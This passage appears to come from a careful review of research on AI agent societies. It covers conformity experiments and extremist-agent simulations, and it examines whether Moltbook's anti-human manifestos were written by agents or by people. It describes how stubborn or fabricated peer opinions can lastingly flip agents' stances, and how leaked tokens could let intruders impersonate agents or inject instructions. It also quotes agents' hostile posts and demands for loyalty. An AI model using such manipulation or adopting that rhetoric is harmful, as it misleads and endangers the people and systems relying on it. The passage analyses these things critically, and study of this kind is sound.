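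The tipping points are harder to compare with one another. The Llama 3 test used a larger population, a shorter memory and only three runs. For the other models, the team counted a takeover only if it happened within 30 rounds, so it would have missed slower ones. One agent is 4% of a population of 24, so the percentages are coarse. Even so, the spread from 2% to 67% is too wide for these details to explain, so 10% is a poor guide to any particular model. With Llama 3.1, a population that agreed on Q abandoned it without any zealots. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which the tipping point for people was 25%, and estimates from real social change that range from 0.3% to 40%.

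Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that these results can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what its training text contained about such experiments. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agents recalling training text would ignore the game and choose a predetermined symbol, whereas convergence requires agents to adapt to their partners' choices. In their original study, groups also developed preferences in runs with random six-character strings, which training text is unlikely to have contained.

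The reply is convincing about which name wins, but less so about the strategy of switching to the partner's choice after a failure, which the agents might have learned from any text on coordination games. But wherever the strategy came from, the group still settled on a name that nobody had chosen for it. A bigger limitation is that the letters were equally good and the agents earned points for matching. Followers of an extremist ideology have to accept hostility toward someone, and these experiments can't show whether a group would come to accept that as easily as it settles on M.

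### How a population gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the points and replaced the letters with opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, from open versus closed borders to pizza versus pasta. In a population of 50 agents, the software picked one at a time, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and told it to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous choice. The prompt didn't ask them to agree with anyone.

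The team described the results with two equations:

m = (N_a − N_b) / N

P(m) = ½ { tanh[β(m + h)] + 1 }

N_a and N_b are the numbers of agents supporting opinions A and B, so m runs from −1, when all agents support B, to 1, when all support A. P(m) is the probability that the next agent picks A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that also runs from −1 to 1. The strength of the pull toward the majority is β, and h is the model's own bias on the question, which is positive if it favours A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an external field.

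We can see how a population gets stuck by comparing a weak bias toward A (h = 0.1) with a stronger one (h = 0.4), with β set to 2 in both cases. These values are invented, but the probabilities follow from the equation.

| Agents supporting A, out of 50 | m | Chance that the next agent picks A, weak bias | Chance that the next agent picks A, stronger bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (44%) | −0.12 | 48% | 75% |
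| 20 (40%) | −0.20 | 40% | 69% |
| 15 (30%) | −0.40 | 23% | 50% |
| 2 (4%) | −0.92 | 4% | 11% |

Support for A grows whenever the chance of picking A is higher than A's current share, and shrinks whenever it is lower. With the weak bias, a population with 22 supporters of A tends to recover, because the chance of picking A is 48% and A's share is 44%. A population with 15 supporters tends to lose more of them until only about two remain, and then stays at that level, even though any of its agents would pick A 60% of the time if the others were evenly split. With the stronger bias, the chance is higher than the current share in every row, so the population recovers from any starting point.

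A population can get stuck on the side its agents don't favour only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, which lies between the two biases in the example. De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each model and opinion pair. More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, they started populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. Populations with pairs inside the limit generally stayed on that side, and the others returned to the favoured side.

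The team then added stubborn agents who always gave the same opinion. If z is the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and s is 1 or −1 depending on which side the stubborn agents take, then the overall balance of opinion settles where

m_tot = tanh[β(m_tot + h)] + z(s − m_tot)

In the example with the weak bias, suppose that nearly all 50 ordinary agents support A. According to this equation, 15 stubborn supporters of B are enough to tip them to B (z must exceed about 0.28). When the 15 leave, about 48 of the ordinary agents support B, so each agent asked reads a list dominated by B and has only about a 4% chance of picking A. The effect of the manipulation persists through the list even though the agents don't remember it. Physicists call this hysteresis, the dependence of a system's state on its past. Bringing the population back would take about six stubborn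 supporters of A, fewer than 15 because the agents' own bias favors A.

Adding 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents shifted it from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the shift persisted after the stubborn agents left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The 35 agents in the first case were a large minority, at 41% of the combined 85, but for some opinion pairs fewer than 10% can be enough, according to the paper. Agents respond to the balance of opinion they see, so a small group could also make itself look larger by posting more often. An attacker might not need a network, since a fabricated list of peers' opinions would have the same effect on a single agent.

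The paper's title overstates the result by calling it "misalignment", which here means only that a population has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. A group that favours pizza but gets stuck on pasta would count. None of the opinion pairs includes the view that hostility toward an out-group is necessary, so the study shows how a population could hold on to an extremist view but not that it would accept one.

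It is also uncertain whether the agents were responding to social pressure. Each one read 49 lines in the same format, nearly all ending in the same phrase, and then had to produce one more. Language models tend to continue patterns, and this could explain much of β without any social pressure. Five versions of the prompt produced the same S-shaped curve, but every version kept the list. Presenting the same lines as the results of coin tosses would help separate the two explanations. The danger to someone running a network of agents would be much the same either way, but if the agents were only continuing a pattern, the remedy might be as simple as changing how the software displays other agents' opinions.

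The team also turned the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models generally followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. It is unknown whether newer models with time to reason would be easier or harder to trap.

### One extremist or ten

Chen and colleagues used newer models and gave their agents personas, memories and a network of neighbours. Their framework, EXAM, covers a congressional election, a financial crisis, a local epidemic and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first three scenarios, agents rate their attitudes from 1 to 7, such as how willing they are to withdraw their savings from the bank. The team measured drift, which is how far the population's average rating moved toward the ratings fixed in the extremists' prompts.

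In the election scenario, the drift lasted in three models (+2.8 to +2.9 points) but mostly faded in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.9). More than 77% of ratings from each of the other three models ended at or near one end of the scale, compared with 42% of Claude's. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers that would explain the gap.

The financial crisis scenario, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, varied the number of extremists. They urged everyone to empty their accounts, sell their investments and pass on rumours of collapse. The team averaged the drift over four attitudes:

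| Extremists among 104 agents | Drift of the whole population | Part due to the extremists' own ratings | Drift of the ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.796 | 0.033 | +2.790 |
| 5 | +2.830 | 0.165 | +2.800 |
| 10 | +2.825 | 0.329 | +2.761 |

The population average includes the extremists, so they raise it even if they persuade nobody, but a single extremist raises it very little. The average willingness to join a bank run started at 4.067, and replacing one average agent with an extremist who always answers 7 adds only (7 − 4.067)/104 ≈ 0.03. The measured drift on that question was +2.27, so nearly all of it came from ordinary agents changing their ratings.

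One agent in 104 is far below the tipping point in the model of Xie and colleagues, so it is odd that one had as much effect as ten. The reason may be how EXAM spreads messages. Its default rule, borrowed from models of disease, starts with the extremists infected and passes their narrative from each infected agent to its neighbours. Infected agents remain sources permanently, so in a connected network one can reach everyone, and adding nine more changes little. Under this rule, agents passed the narrative on whether or not they would have chosen to repeat it. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an ideology spread only if agents repeated it or wrote it down. EXAM is therefore better evidence of how agents react to a narrative that surrounds them than of how readily they pass it on.

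The epidemic results fit this explanation. The extremists opposed vaccines, masks and public health rules, and the team placed them at random, in a cluster or at the best-connected points of the network. The team also tried a second rule, under which infected agents could recover and stop spreading the story. The drift was between +3.1 and +3.7 in every combination, and over 96% of it appeared in the first round. It was largest when the extremists held the best-connected positions and infected agents could recover. But the paper gives only averages over three runs, without margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of half a point is meaningful.

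### Did the extremists cause the shift?

In the three opinion scenarios, Chen and colleagues compare the agents' final ratings with a single survey taken before any interaction. By the end, the agents had read the extremist narrative and a description of their social surroundings, and after each round they had written a diary entry about their own ratings. Any of these could have changed their answers. There was no control run in which the same agents went through the same rounds without extremists. The researchers list the single survey among their limitations.

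This gap matters most for the financial crisis scenario. It involves mortgage defaults, hidden losses and tightening credit, and an agent that reflects on such things in a diary for five rounds may become more alarmed without any encouragement. The results for one, five and ten extremists are also nearly identical, as one would expect if something common to all three conditions had caused the drift. Saturation would produce the same pattern, so the table can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

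The extremists are a more plausible cause in the epidemic. Average willingness to get vaccinated started at 5.3 and fell by about three points. An outbreak gives people no obvious reason to turn against vaccines, so the anti-vaccine message is the most likely source of the change, though the size of its effect is uncertain. A better control than a network without extremists would be one with a few agents who have fixed moderate opinions and whose messages spread by the same rules. It would show how much of the drift comes from how extreme the message is and how much from hearing any message so persistently.

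The prisoner's dilemma experiment has a proper control, in which the same population plays five rounds without extremists. In each round, every agent plays each of its neighbours and either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The extremists always defect. Adding them lowered the cooperation rate from 0.954 to 0.830 with GPT-5.5 and from 0.779 to 0.654 with GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30%, to 1.538, not far above what universal defection would give.

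These figures support the claim that extremists lowered cooperation, but only part of the fall came from defection spreading through the population. Five agents who never cooperate would lower GPT-5.5's rate to about 0.91 even if nobody else changed. Ordinary agents also had good reason to protect themselves by no longer cooperating with a neighbour who always defected, which is different from adopting that neighbour's attitude. Each extremist had six neighbours. If ordinary agents had cooperated with extremists at the usual rate in the first round and never again, but treated one another as before, the rate would have been about 0.87 for GPT-5.5 and 0.71 for GLM-4.7. The observed rates were lower, at 0.83 and 0.65. By this rough estimate, between a third and a half of the fall came from ordinary agents cooperating less with each other.

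The memory instructions may have contributed to that. After each round, every ordinary agent rewrote a private note of at most two sentences, focusing on whether cooperation or defection felt safer, and the note then went into its context for every game. One agent wrote, "Cooperation feels unsafe after Agent 13's betrayal." It had judged cooperation in general by one neighbour's behaviour, and it carried that judgement into games with neighbours who had done nothing wrong. The software already gave each agent a record of its recent games with each opponent, so a note that only named the defectors might have confined more of the damage to games with them.

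## Who wrote the anti-human posts on Moltbook

Chen and colleagues chose the extremists in their simulations and fixed their opinions in advance. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had no experimenter. Within days, manifestos declaring humanity obsolete appeared there, and some observers saw them as evidence that agents had turned against people on their own. People could easily post as agents, so it is hard to establish who wrote the manifestos and therefore whether those observers were right.

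Moltbook works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts, except that only agents are supposed to write. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traced how an OpenClaw agent joined. Its owner installed a "skill", a file of instructions that told the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. At each heartbeat, the agent then fetched a list of steps from Moltbook's server and followed them, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. Registration took a single request to the server, and a person then confirmed the agent by email and with a post on X.

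The skill also suggested topics. One suggestion was to "start a discussion about AI/agent life" (quoted in Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). An agent could therefore write about its own nature without its owner asking, but Moltbook had still prompted it to.

### What the posts said

For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the 44,411 posts from before 1 February that Moltbook's public interface returned. One prominent post, "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", rejected the idea that agents are tools, called on them to act together, and promoted a cryptocurrency called $SHIPYARD. An account named Hackerclaw posted 4,535 nearly identical messages around the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". Accounts called Shellraiser and KingMolt claimed authority over the other agents and demanded loyalty, and both names were also attached to coins.

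The invented religions were stranger and mostly milder. Crustafarianism drew on crustaceans and molting. According to its founding post, 63 seats for prophets were still open. The Church of MEOWL promised that "holders", presumably of its coin, would be spared when Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, took over.

Few of these posts meet Berger's definition of extremism. Crustafarianism has no enemy, and refusing to obey people is different from believing that agents must harm people to survive. "No more humans" comes closest because it demands the removal of the out-group, but it is a slogan with no explanation of why agents could not prosper alongside people.

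The public reacted strongly to Moltbook. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. A related memecoin rose by 1,800%. But according to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

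### An open database and inflated numbers

On 31 January the cloud security company Wiz found a key in the code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that this key opened the entire production database, including 1.5 million access tokens that each let the holder post as a particular agent. Visitors could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz demonstrated by changing one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that an intruder could also have used the tokens to inject malicious instructions.

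Moltbook closed the last of these holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. All the posts that Jiang and colleagues collected therefore date from a period when outsiders could have written or altered them. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else did so, but a person could impersonate an agent without breaking in. Text sent to the server with an ordinary web request would appear as an agent's post.

The database linked the 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But the ratio doesn't show whether the humans or their agents wrote the posts. An owner with 88 agents is unlikely to have typed for all of them, and could more easily have given them all the same instructions and left them running.

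Most of the registered agents had also published nothing. Jiang and colleagues counted 12,684 that had created a post or a submolt by the end of January, less than 1% of the 1.5 million registered. By 9 March, when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data, 120,811 accounts had written at least one post. These counts are a better guide to the forum's size than registrations, although one person could still run many of the accounts.

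The early vote counts are unreliable. Shellraiser's most popular post had 316,857 upvotes in the January data, 25 times the number of agents that had posted anything. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which runs to March, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have corrected the votes or deleted the posts. In the exposed database, KingMolt had 502,223 points of karma, the forum's measure of reputation, but 18 followers. Reports that anti-human posts were hugely popular with other agents relied on numbers like these.

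### How common hostile posts were

Jiang and colleagues had two annotators label a random sample of 381 posts by topic and level of harm. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on about 92% of the sample and then labelled the rest. The "toxic" level covers insults, harassment and hate speech. "Manipulative" covers anti-human rhetoric along with flattery, appeals to fear, exclusion and demands for obedience, so the study gives no separate figure for anti-human posts. Two further levels, "edgy" and "malicious", made up 8.4% and 1.4% of posts. The table shows three of the nine topics.

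| Topic | Share of all posts | Safe | Toxic | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 32.4% | 71.8% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Viewpoint (philosophy, power, aesthetics) | 20.3% | 50.2% | 30.3% | 16.6% |
| Politics | 1.4% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 5.8% |
| All nine topics | 100% | 73.0% | 10.4% | 6.7% |

By contrast, 93% of Technology posts were safe. The manipulative column contains an error, because its percentages imply about 3,170 manipulative posts in Socializing and Viewpoint alone, but the study counts only 2,977 across all nine topics.

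Of the 4,634 toxic posts, 3,987 (86%) appeared between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, up from 35 in the previous hour. Two thirds of the about 7,490 posts in that hour were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Outside that hour, about 1.8% of posts were toxic and 5.4% were manipulative.

Jiang and colleagues compare the burst to crowd frenzy and note that "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" had appeared less than an hour earlier. Hackerclaw is a simpler explanation. The study doesn't report when that account posted its 4,535 messages, but "No more humans" would most naturally count as toxic or manipulative, and the other hours contain only 2,649 such posts in total. Hackerclaw must then have posted many of its messages within that one hour. If so, one account repeating itself produced most of what looked like thousands of agents turning hostile.

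The study also found that busier hours tended to be more harmful (a correlation of 0.77). Hackerclaw can't explain all of that, because the relationship is just as strong when the hours are compared by rank, which limits the influence of one extreme hour. But both activity and harmful posts increased as the forum grew, so the correlation doesn't show that crowding made agents more hostile.

A few accounts also produced much of the harmful content later on. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts and comments and found that ten accounts had written 20.5% of everything toxic, manipulative or malicious. The overall level of harm in their study is hard to compare with January's because they used a cruder automatic method, which rated only 0.2% of political content as safe.

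Li's keyword search provides the only estimate for anti-human content by itself, finding it in 0.43% of posts before the security breach and 0.06% afterwards. The keywords included "obsolete", "replace humanity" and "humans are", which would also match many harmless sentences. They did not include "no more humans". Adding Hackerclaw's messages would raise the January figure to about 10%, so the share depends almost entirely on how one counts this one spammer.

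### Li's timing test

Li tried to identify the authors from the times at which accounts posted. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li listed the gaps between each account's posts and calculated their coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = s / m

Here m is the average gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. Dividing by m makes an account that posts hourly comparable with one that posts daily. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those between 0.5 and 1.0 as mixed, and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans.

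Here are two invented accounts that each make five posts in 16 hours:

| Account | Gaps in hours | m | s | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on a timer | 4.0, 4.5, 3.5, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| An agent that a person prompts | 0.2, 0.3, 15.0, 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.35 | 1.59 |

Both accounts post every four hours on average. But the second makes three posts within half an hour, perhaps because its owner is playing with it in the evening, and two more the next day.

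Li published results on 7 February and a revised version with more data five days later:

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Authors | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts an author needed for classification | 3 | 5 |
| Authors with too few posts | 64.5% | 82.4% |
| Autonomous, among the rest | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed, among the rest | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced, among the rest | 36.8% | 54.8% |

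The later headline figure of 54.8% excludes more than four fifths of the authors. Of everyone who posted, the test classified 9.6% as human-influenced and 2.7% as autonomous, and was inconclusive for the rest.

Li checked the timing against other signs of human involvement. In the first version, 18.3% of authors with the most regular timing belonged to X accounts with no followers, compared with 28.5% of those with the most irregular timing. A language model also scored posts for advertising, signs of a completed assignment and forced talk about being an AI, and the most irregular group's average score was twice that of the most regular group. Numbered names such as "MoltBot_1", which suggest that one person registered a batch of agents, showed no clear trend.

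In the first version, Li presented this agreement as strong evidence for the method and argued that a test measuring only random variation would show no such relationship with content or ownership. In the second version, both relationships had disappeared. Li now described the signals as independent aspects of human influence, but by the standard of the first version, this result counts against the test. Part of the change may come from the content scores, which were based on simple pattern matching instead of a language model in the second version, but that doesn't explain why the link with ownership disappeared too.

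### Accounts that the test would get wrong

The timing test measures when something triggered a post. It can't tell who decided what the post would say, and it can also be wrong about the trigger. The CoV values in this table follow from four invented posting patterns:

| What happens | CoV | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An owner writes an anti-human creed into the persona file, and the agent posts from it every four hours | Near 0 | Autonomous |
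| An agent wakes on a timer and posts on a random fifth of those occasions, with no human involvement | 0.89 | Mixed |
| An agent posts every hour from 9:00 to 19:00, then stops because its owner closes the laptop for the night | 1.71 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it | 1.46 | Human-influenced |

The persona in the top row is the most serious problem for a study of authorship, because a person chose the ideology and the test would still attribute it to the agent. Li accepts that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but an owner who writes a persona doesn't need to, because the agent posts on its own heartbeat.

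The second row matters for the anti-human posts because Moltbook's checklist let the agent decide whether to post. An agent that posts with probability p each time it wakes has a CoV of √(1 − p), so it scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. The author of the first anti-human post in Li's data scored 0.881, as expected of an unprompted agent that posts on about 22% of its wake-ups. A person prompting the agent now and then could produce the same score.

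Moltbook really did go offline after the breach, as in the last row. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the later calculation, but doesn't mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in, even perfectly regular agents that posted both before and after it would usually have counted as human-influenced.

Results from the forum itself also show that accounts can post irregularly without a person typing each post. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting in March, and 99 had irregular timing. Yet they typically acted again within four minutes, and one account's median gap was 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, which is faster than anyone can type. These figures include comments, which Li left out of the later calculation. A person may well have started the scripts, but that involves far less direction of an agent than writing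 each post.

Li relies mainly on the restart after the outage to validate the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's access, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Li later reports a high share of autonomous accounts from 3 to 6 February, and explains it by saying that heartbeat agents needed no reconnection and returned before the humans. The two explanations can't both be true. The 36.9% figure comes from the classification in the paper's first version, and the revised figure for irregular accounts is 54.8%.

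Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart, not 44. That period also includes 1 and 2 February, when Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity.

### Where each story began

Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had gone viral, looked up its author's timing, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. These are the results from the revised version:

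| Theme | Timing of the first author | Decline after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" (agents on their owners) | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

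None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence because only 15.3% of classifiable authors were clearly autonomous. If the four classifiable first authors had been drawn at random from all classifiable authors, the chance that none was clearly autonomous would still have been about 51% (0.847⁴).

Li's verdict on the anti-human manifestos rests on their decline. Li argues that the theme faded because people had to reconnect their agents before they could promote it again. But the "my human" theme, which Li attributes to the platform's own suggestions, fell more steeply than consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, and Li attributes that drop to a temporary disruption of the suggestions. A large decline is therefore compatible with more than one kind of origin, and any of these themes might have lost its novelty. The anti-human theme was also rare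 before the decline, so the departure of a few prolific accounts could have greatly reduced it.

Li also judged some posts by their style. The first post about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers this too sophisticated for an untrained system and typical of careful human writing, but modern language models write such posts easily. Idle copies of Claude Opus 4 also discussed consciousness unprompted, so it is the viral theme that agents were most likely to reach without their owners' help. The absurd humour of the Crustafarian post is no better evidence of a human author, since a model can produce that too.

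### How much people directed the famous posts

The Hackerclaw account probably used a script to post its slogans. It sent thousands of nearly identical ones seconds apart, despite Moltbook's limit of one post every 30 minutes. This pattern suggests a program repeating a fixed message. An agent could have written that program by itself, but there is no evidence that one did.

The posts that promoted coins were more likely goal-directed. The agents' owners stood to profit from attention, and talk of kings and rebellion attracted it. The agents may still have chosen the rhetoric themselves. If an owner asked only for an honest advertisement and the agent added the call to revolt, the hostility would count as unrequested. The public posts don't show which happened, because they don't include the owners' instructions.

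Li goes further, describing the viral material as human performances staged through AI. That is plausible for some of it, and Stewart's work on the screenshots is more direct evidence for it than the timing is. But many ordinary posts probably came from agents following their heartbeats. Around 1 March, Moltbook changed its checklist to tell agents not to post just because time had passed, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts per day fell by 48%. They had only a few days of data after the change, but people typing posts themselves would have had little reason to respond to a line in a file meant for agents.

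The first anti-human manifesto and Crustafarianism remain unclassified because nobody has shown that an agent produced either without human direction, and the timing evidence is too weak to show that a person wrote them. Classifying them would require each agent's persona file, its memory and the messages its owner sent before the post appeared.

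## How views and norms changed in long-running agent societies

Agents that read and answer one another for a long time could grow more alike, split into camps or become more hostile. Researchers have looked for such changes on two social networks for agents, including Moltbook, in a simulated social network and in a set of small virtual worlds. Connected agents grew more alike on one of the networks, and hostile comments on Moltbook tended to appear in the same threads. But the Moltbook studies seem to contradict one another, and none of this research tracked whether agents' opinions of an out-group hardened over time.

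### Whether agents grew more alike

The longest record comes from Chirper.ai, a network that resembles X but admits only agents. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents had a backstory (a short persona that the software included in every prompt) and a memory of their own past posts and actions. For comparison, 4,805 agents had no backstory. At each step, the software prompted the agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, replying or following another agent.

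Hashemi and Macy measured how similar two agents were by converting each post into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and averaging the embeddings for each agent. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents than expected by chance, a tendency known as homophily. They also grew more alike after connecting, with the similarity between connected agents rising about sixfold over a year, with or without backstories. Over time, the posts of agents with backstories moved away from those backstories.

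Social influence would explain this rise, but so would two other processes. Agents could unfollow one another, so the links that lasted a year may be those between agents that stayed similar. The whole network may also have become more uniform, for example because Chirper changed the underlying model. Posts became easier to recognise as machine-written over the year, which suggests a general change in style. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs of the same age would distinguish between these explanations. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

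*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) made comparisons of this kind on Moltbook and found no influence. None of the three worked on the timing test, which is by a different Li. The paper defines socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond whatever drift would have happened anyway. Its data cover 290,251 posts up to 8 February. The average content of a day's posts settled within days, but individual posts remained as varied as before. Among agents with at least ten posts, the second half of an agent's output differed little from the first, and agents moved away from the forum's average as often as toward it.

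Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether commenting on someone else's post changed what an agent wrote later. They measured whether the agent's next 20 posts were closer to that post than its previous 20 had been. They repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day, in case the whole forum had moved on to a new subject. The results were almost the same, so commenting had no visible effect on the agent's later posts.

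This is a better test of influence than the one on Chirper, but it covers less than two weeks. A comment on Moltbook is also poor evidence that an agent had absorbed anything it read. Two accounts wrote 18% of the comments in the data. In the larger collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and about 65% of the replies they analysed had no argumentative connection to what they were answering. Few agents stayed long. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had gone silent more than two days before the 40-day collection ended.

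Memory may also explain part of the difference. On Chirper, an agent that replied to a neighbour stored its own reply, so the neighbour's subject entered its memory and could shape later posts. On Moltbook, an agent's reading could shape its later posts only if the agent saved something about it to its memory files.

Neither result is strong evidence about opinions, because this kind of embedding captures a text's subject far better than its stance. For example, "agents can trust humans" and "agents can never trust humans" would probably have very similar embeddings. A population could therefore move from one opinion to the other with little change in these measures.

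### Whether upvotes changed what agents wrote

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, concluded that Moltbook's agents responded strongly to one another. They merged ten public collections of Moltbook data, covering 148,335 agents and just over a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. For 9,214 agents, they compared what each agent posted before and after its most upvoted post. The average similarity between an agent's posts and its profile description fell from 0.345 to 0.256, with declines for 71% of the agents. They took this as evidence that social rewards pull agents away from their personas.

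The drift test had no control group, so the similarity might have fallen without any upvotes. The same paper shows agents moving away from their profiles during their first week, regardless of votes. A bigger problem is mbc-20, a scheme for trading tokens on Moltbook through posts written in a fixed code format. Posts of this kind make up 57.2% of the dataset, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. The test's criteria don't exclude them, so an agent that wrote a popular post in early February and then spent the rest of the month minting tokens would count as having drifted from its persona.

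The agents' posts also rarely reflected their public profiles, so the agents had little profile-based identity to lose. Feng and colleagues paired profiles with random agents' posts and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When they paired each profile with the agent's own posts, just 5.83% of posts exceeded it. Zerhoudi and colleagues likewise found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. The agents may still have followed their personas, because a public profile is often only a tagline, and the instructions that shape an agent are in files that neither team could see.

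Li and colleagues tested more directly whether agents imitated their own successes. They took an agent's posts in groups of ten and picked out the top and bottom 30% by votes. They then measured whether the next ten posts moved toward the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

NP = Δ_bot − Δ_top

NP stands for net progress. Δ_top is the change in distance to the popular posts from one group of ten to the next, and Δ_bot is the change in distance to the unpopular ones. A positive value means that the agent is moving toward what earned votes. Here is the calculation for two invented agents. Both start with ten posts whose average is 0.30 away from their popular posts and 0.30 away from their unpopular ones:

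| What the next ten posts are about | Distance to popular posts | Distance to unpopular posts | Δ_top | Δ_bot | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of what earned votes | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| Minting tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |

The second agent has abandoned everything it used to write about, so it would add to the drift that Feng and colleagues measured. But its net progress is zero because it moved equally far from its popular and unpopular posts. Both findings could therefore be true of the same agent. In the real data, net progress centred on zero and looked the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the votes. Their data end the day before the token posts surged, and they had removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times.

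Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a success. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma and about 35% near the middle of the ranking. But chance alone would produce higher shares among agents that post more. If the most upvoted of an agent's n posts falls at a random point, the expected share is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 43% for an agent with seven posts, the average in this dataset, and close to 50% for one with a hundred. Inflated vote counts in late January could also have raised the share for some agents by making an early post their most popular.

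Changes to Moltbook's instruction files had clearer effects than votes. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, partly because posting declined overall. Agents rarely upvoted comments while the advice to vote appeared only in a reference document. After Moltbook added it to the checklist that agents followed at every heartbeat, the share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, in the few days that the data cover.

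### Complaints without consequences

Teams also disagree about whether Moltbook's agents enforced norms. Feng and colleagues say they did, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of it. Much of this disagreement arises because the teams counted different things.

Feng and colleagues define a norm as a recurring pattern of posts. They grouped similar posts within 189 submolts and asked a language model whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. At least one group did in 130 of the submolts. This definition is very broad, since a thousand copies of an advertisement would also count as a norm. The team used the token posts to check that the method worked.

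The reactions to those token posts are better evidence. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts about the token scheme, and 305 of them complained about it. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also came from 30 communities that the spam had never reached.

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes across 1.3 million posts. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had a downvote. The ten accounts that wrote the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers also looked at the content of replies, using an automatic classifier that labelled only 0.01% of the relations between messages as disagreement. The classifier was trained on human debates and social media conversations, so it may have missed the way agents disagree.

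| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of data (2026) | 28 February | 8 February | 9 March |
| Posts | 1,044,201 | 290,251 | 1,312,238 |
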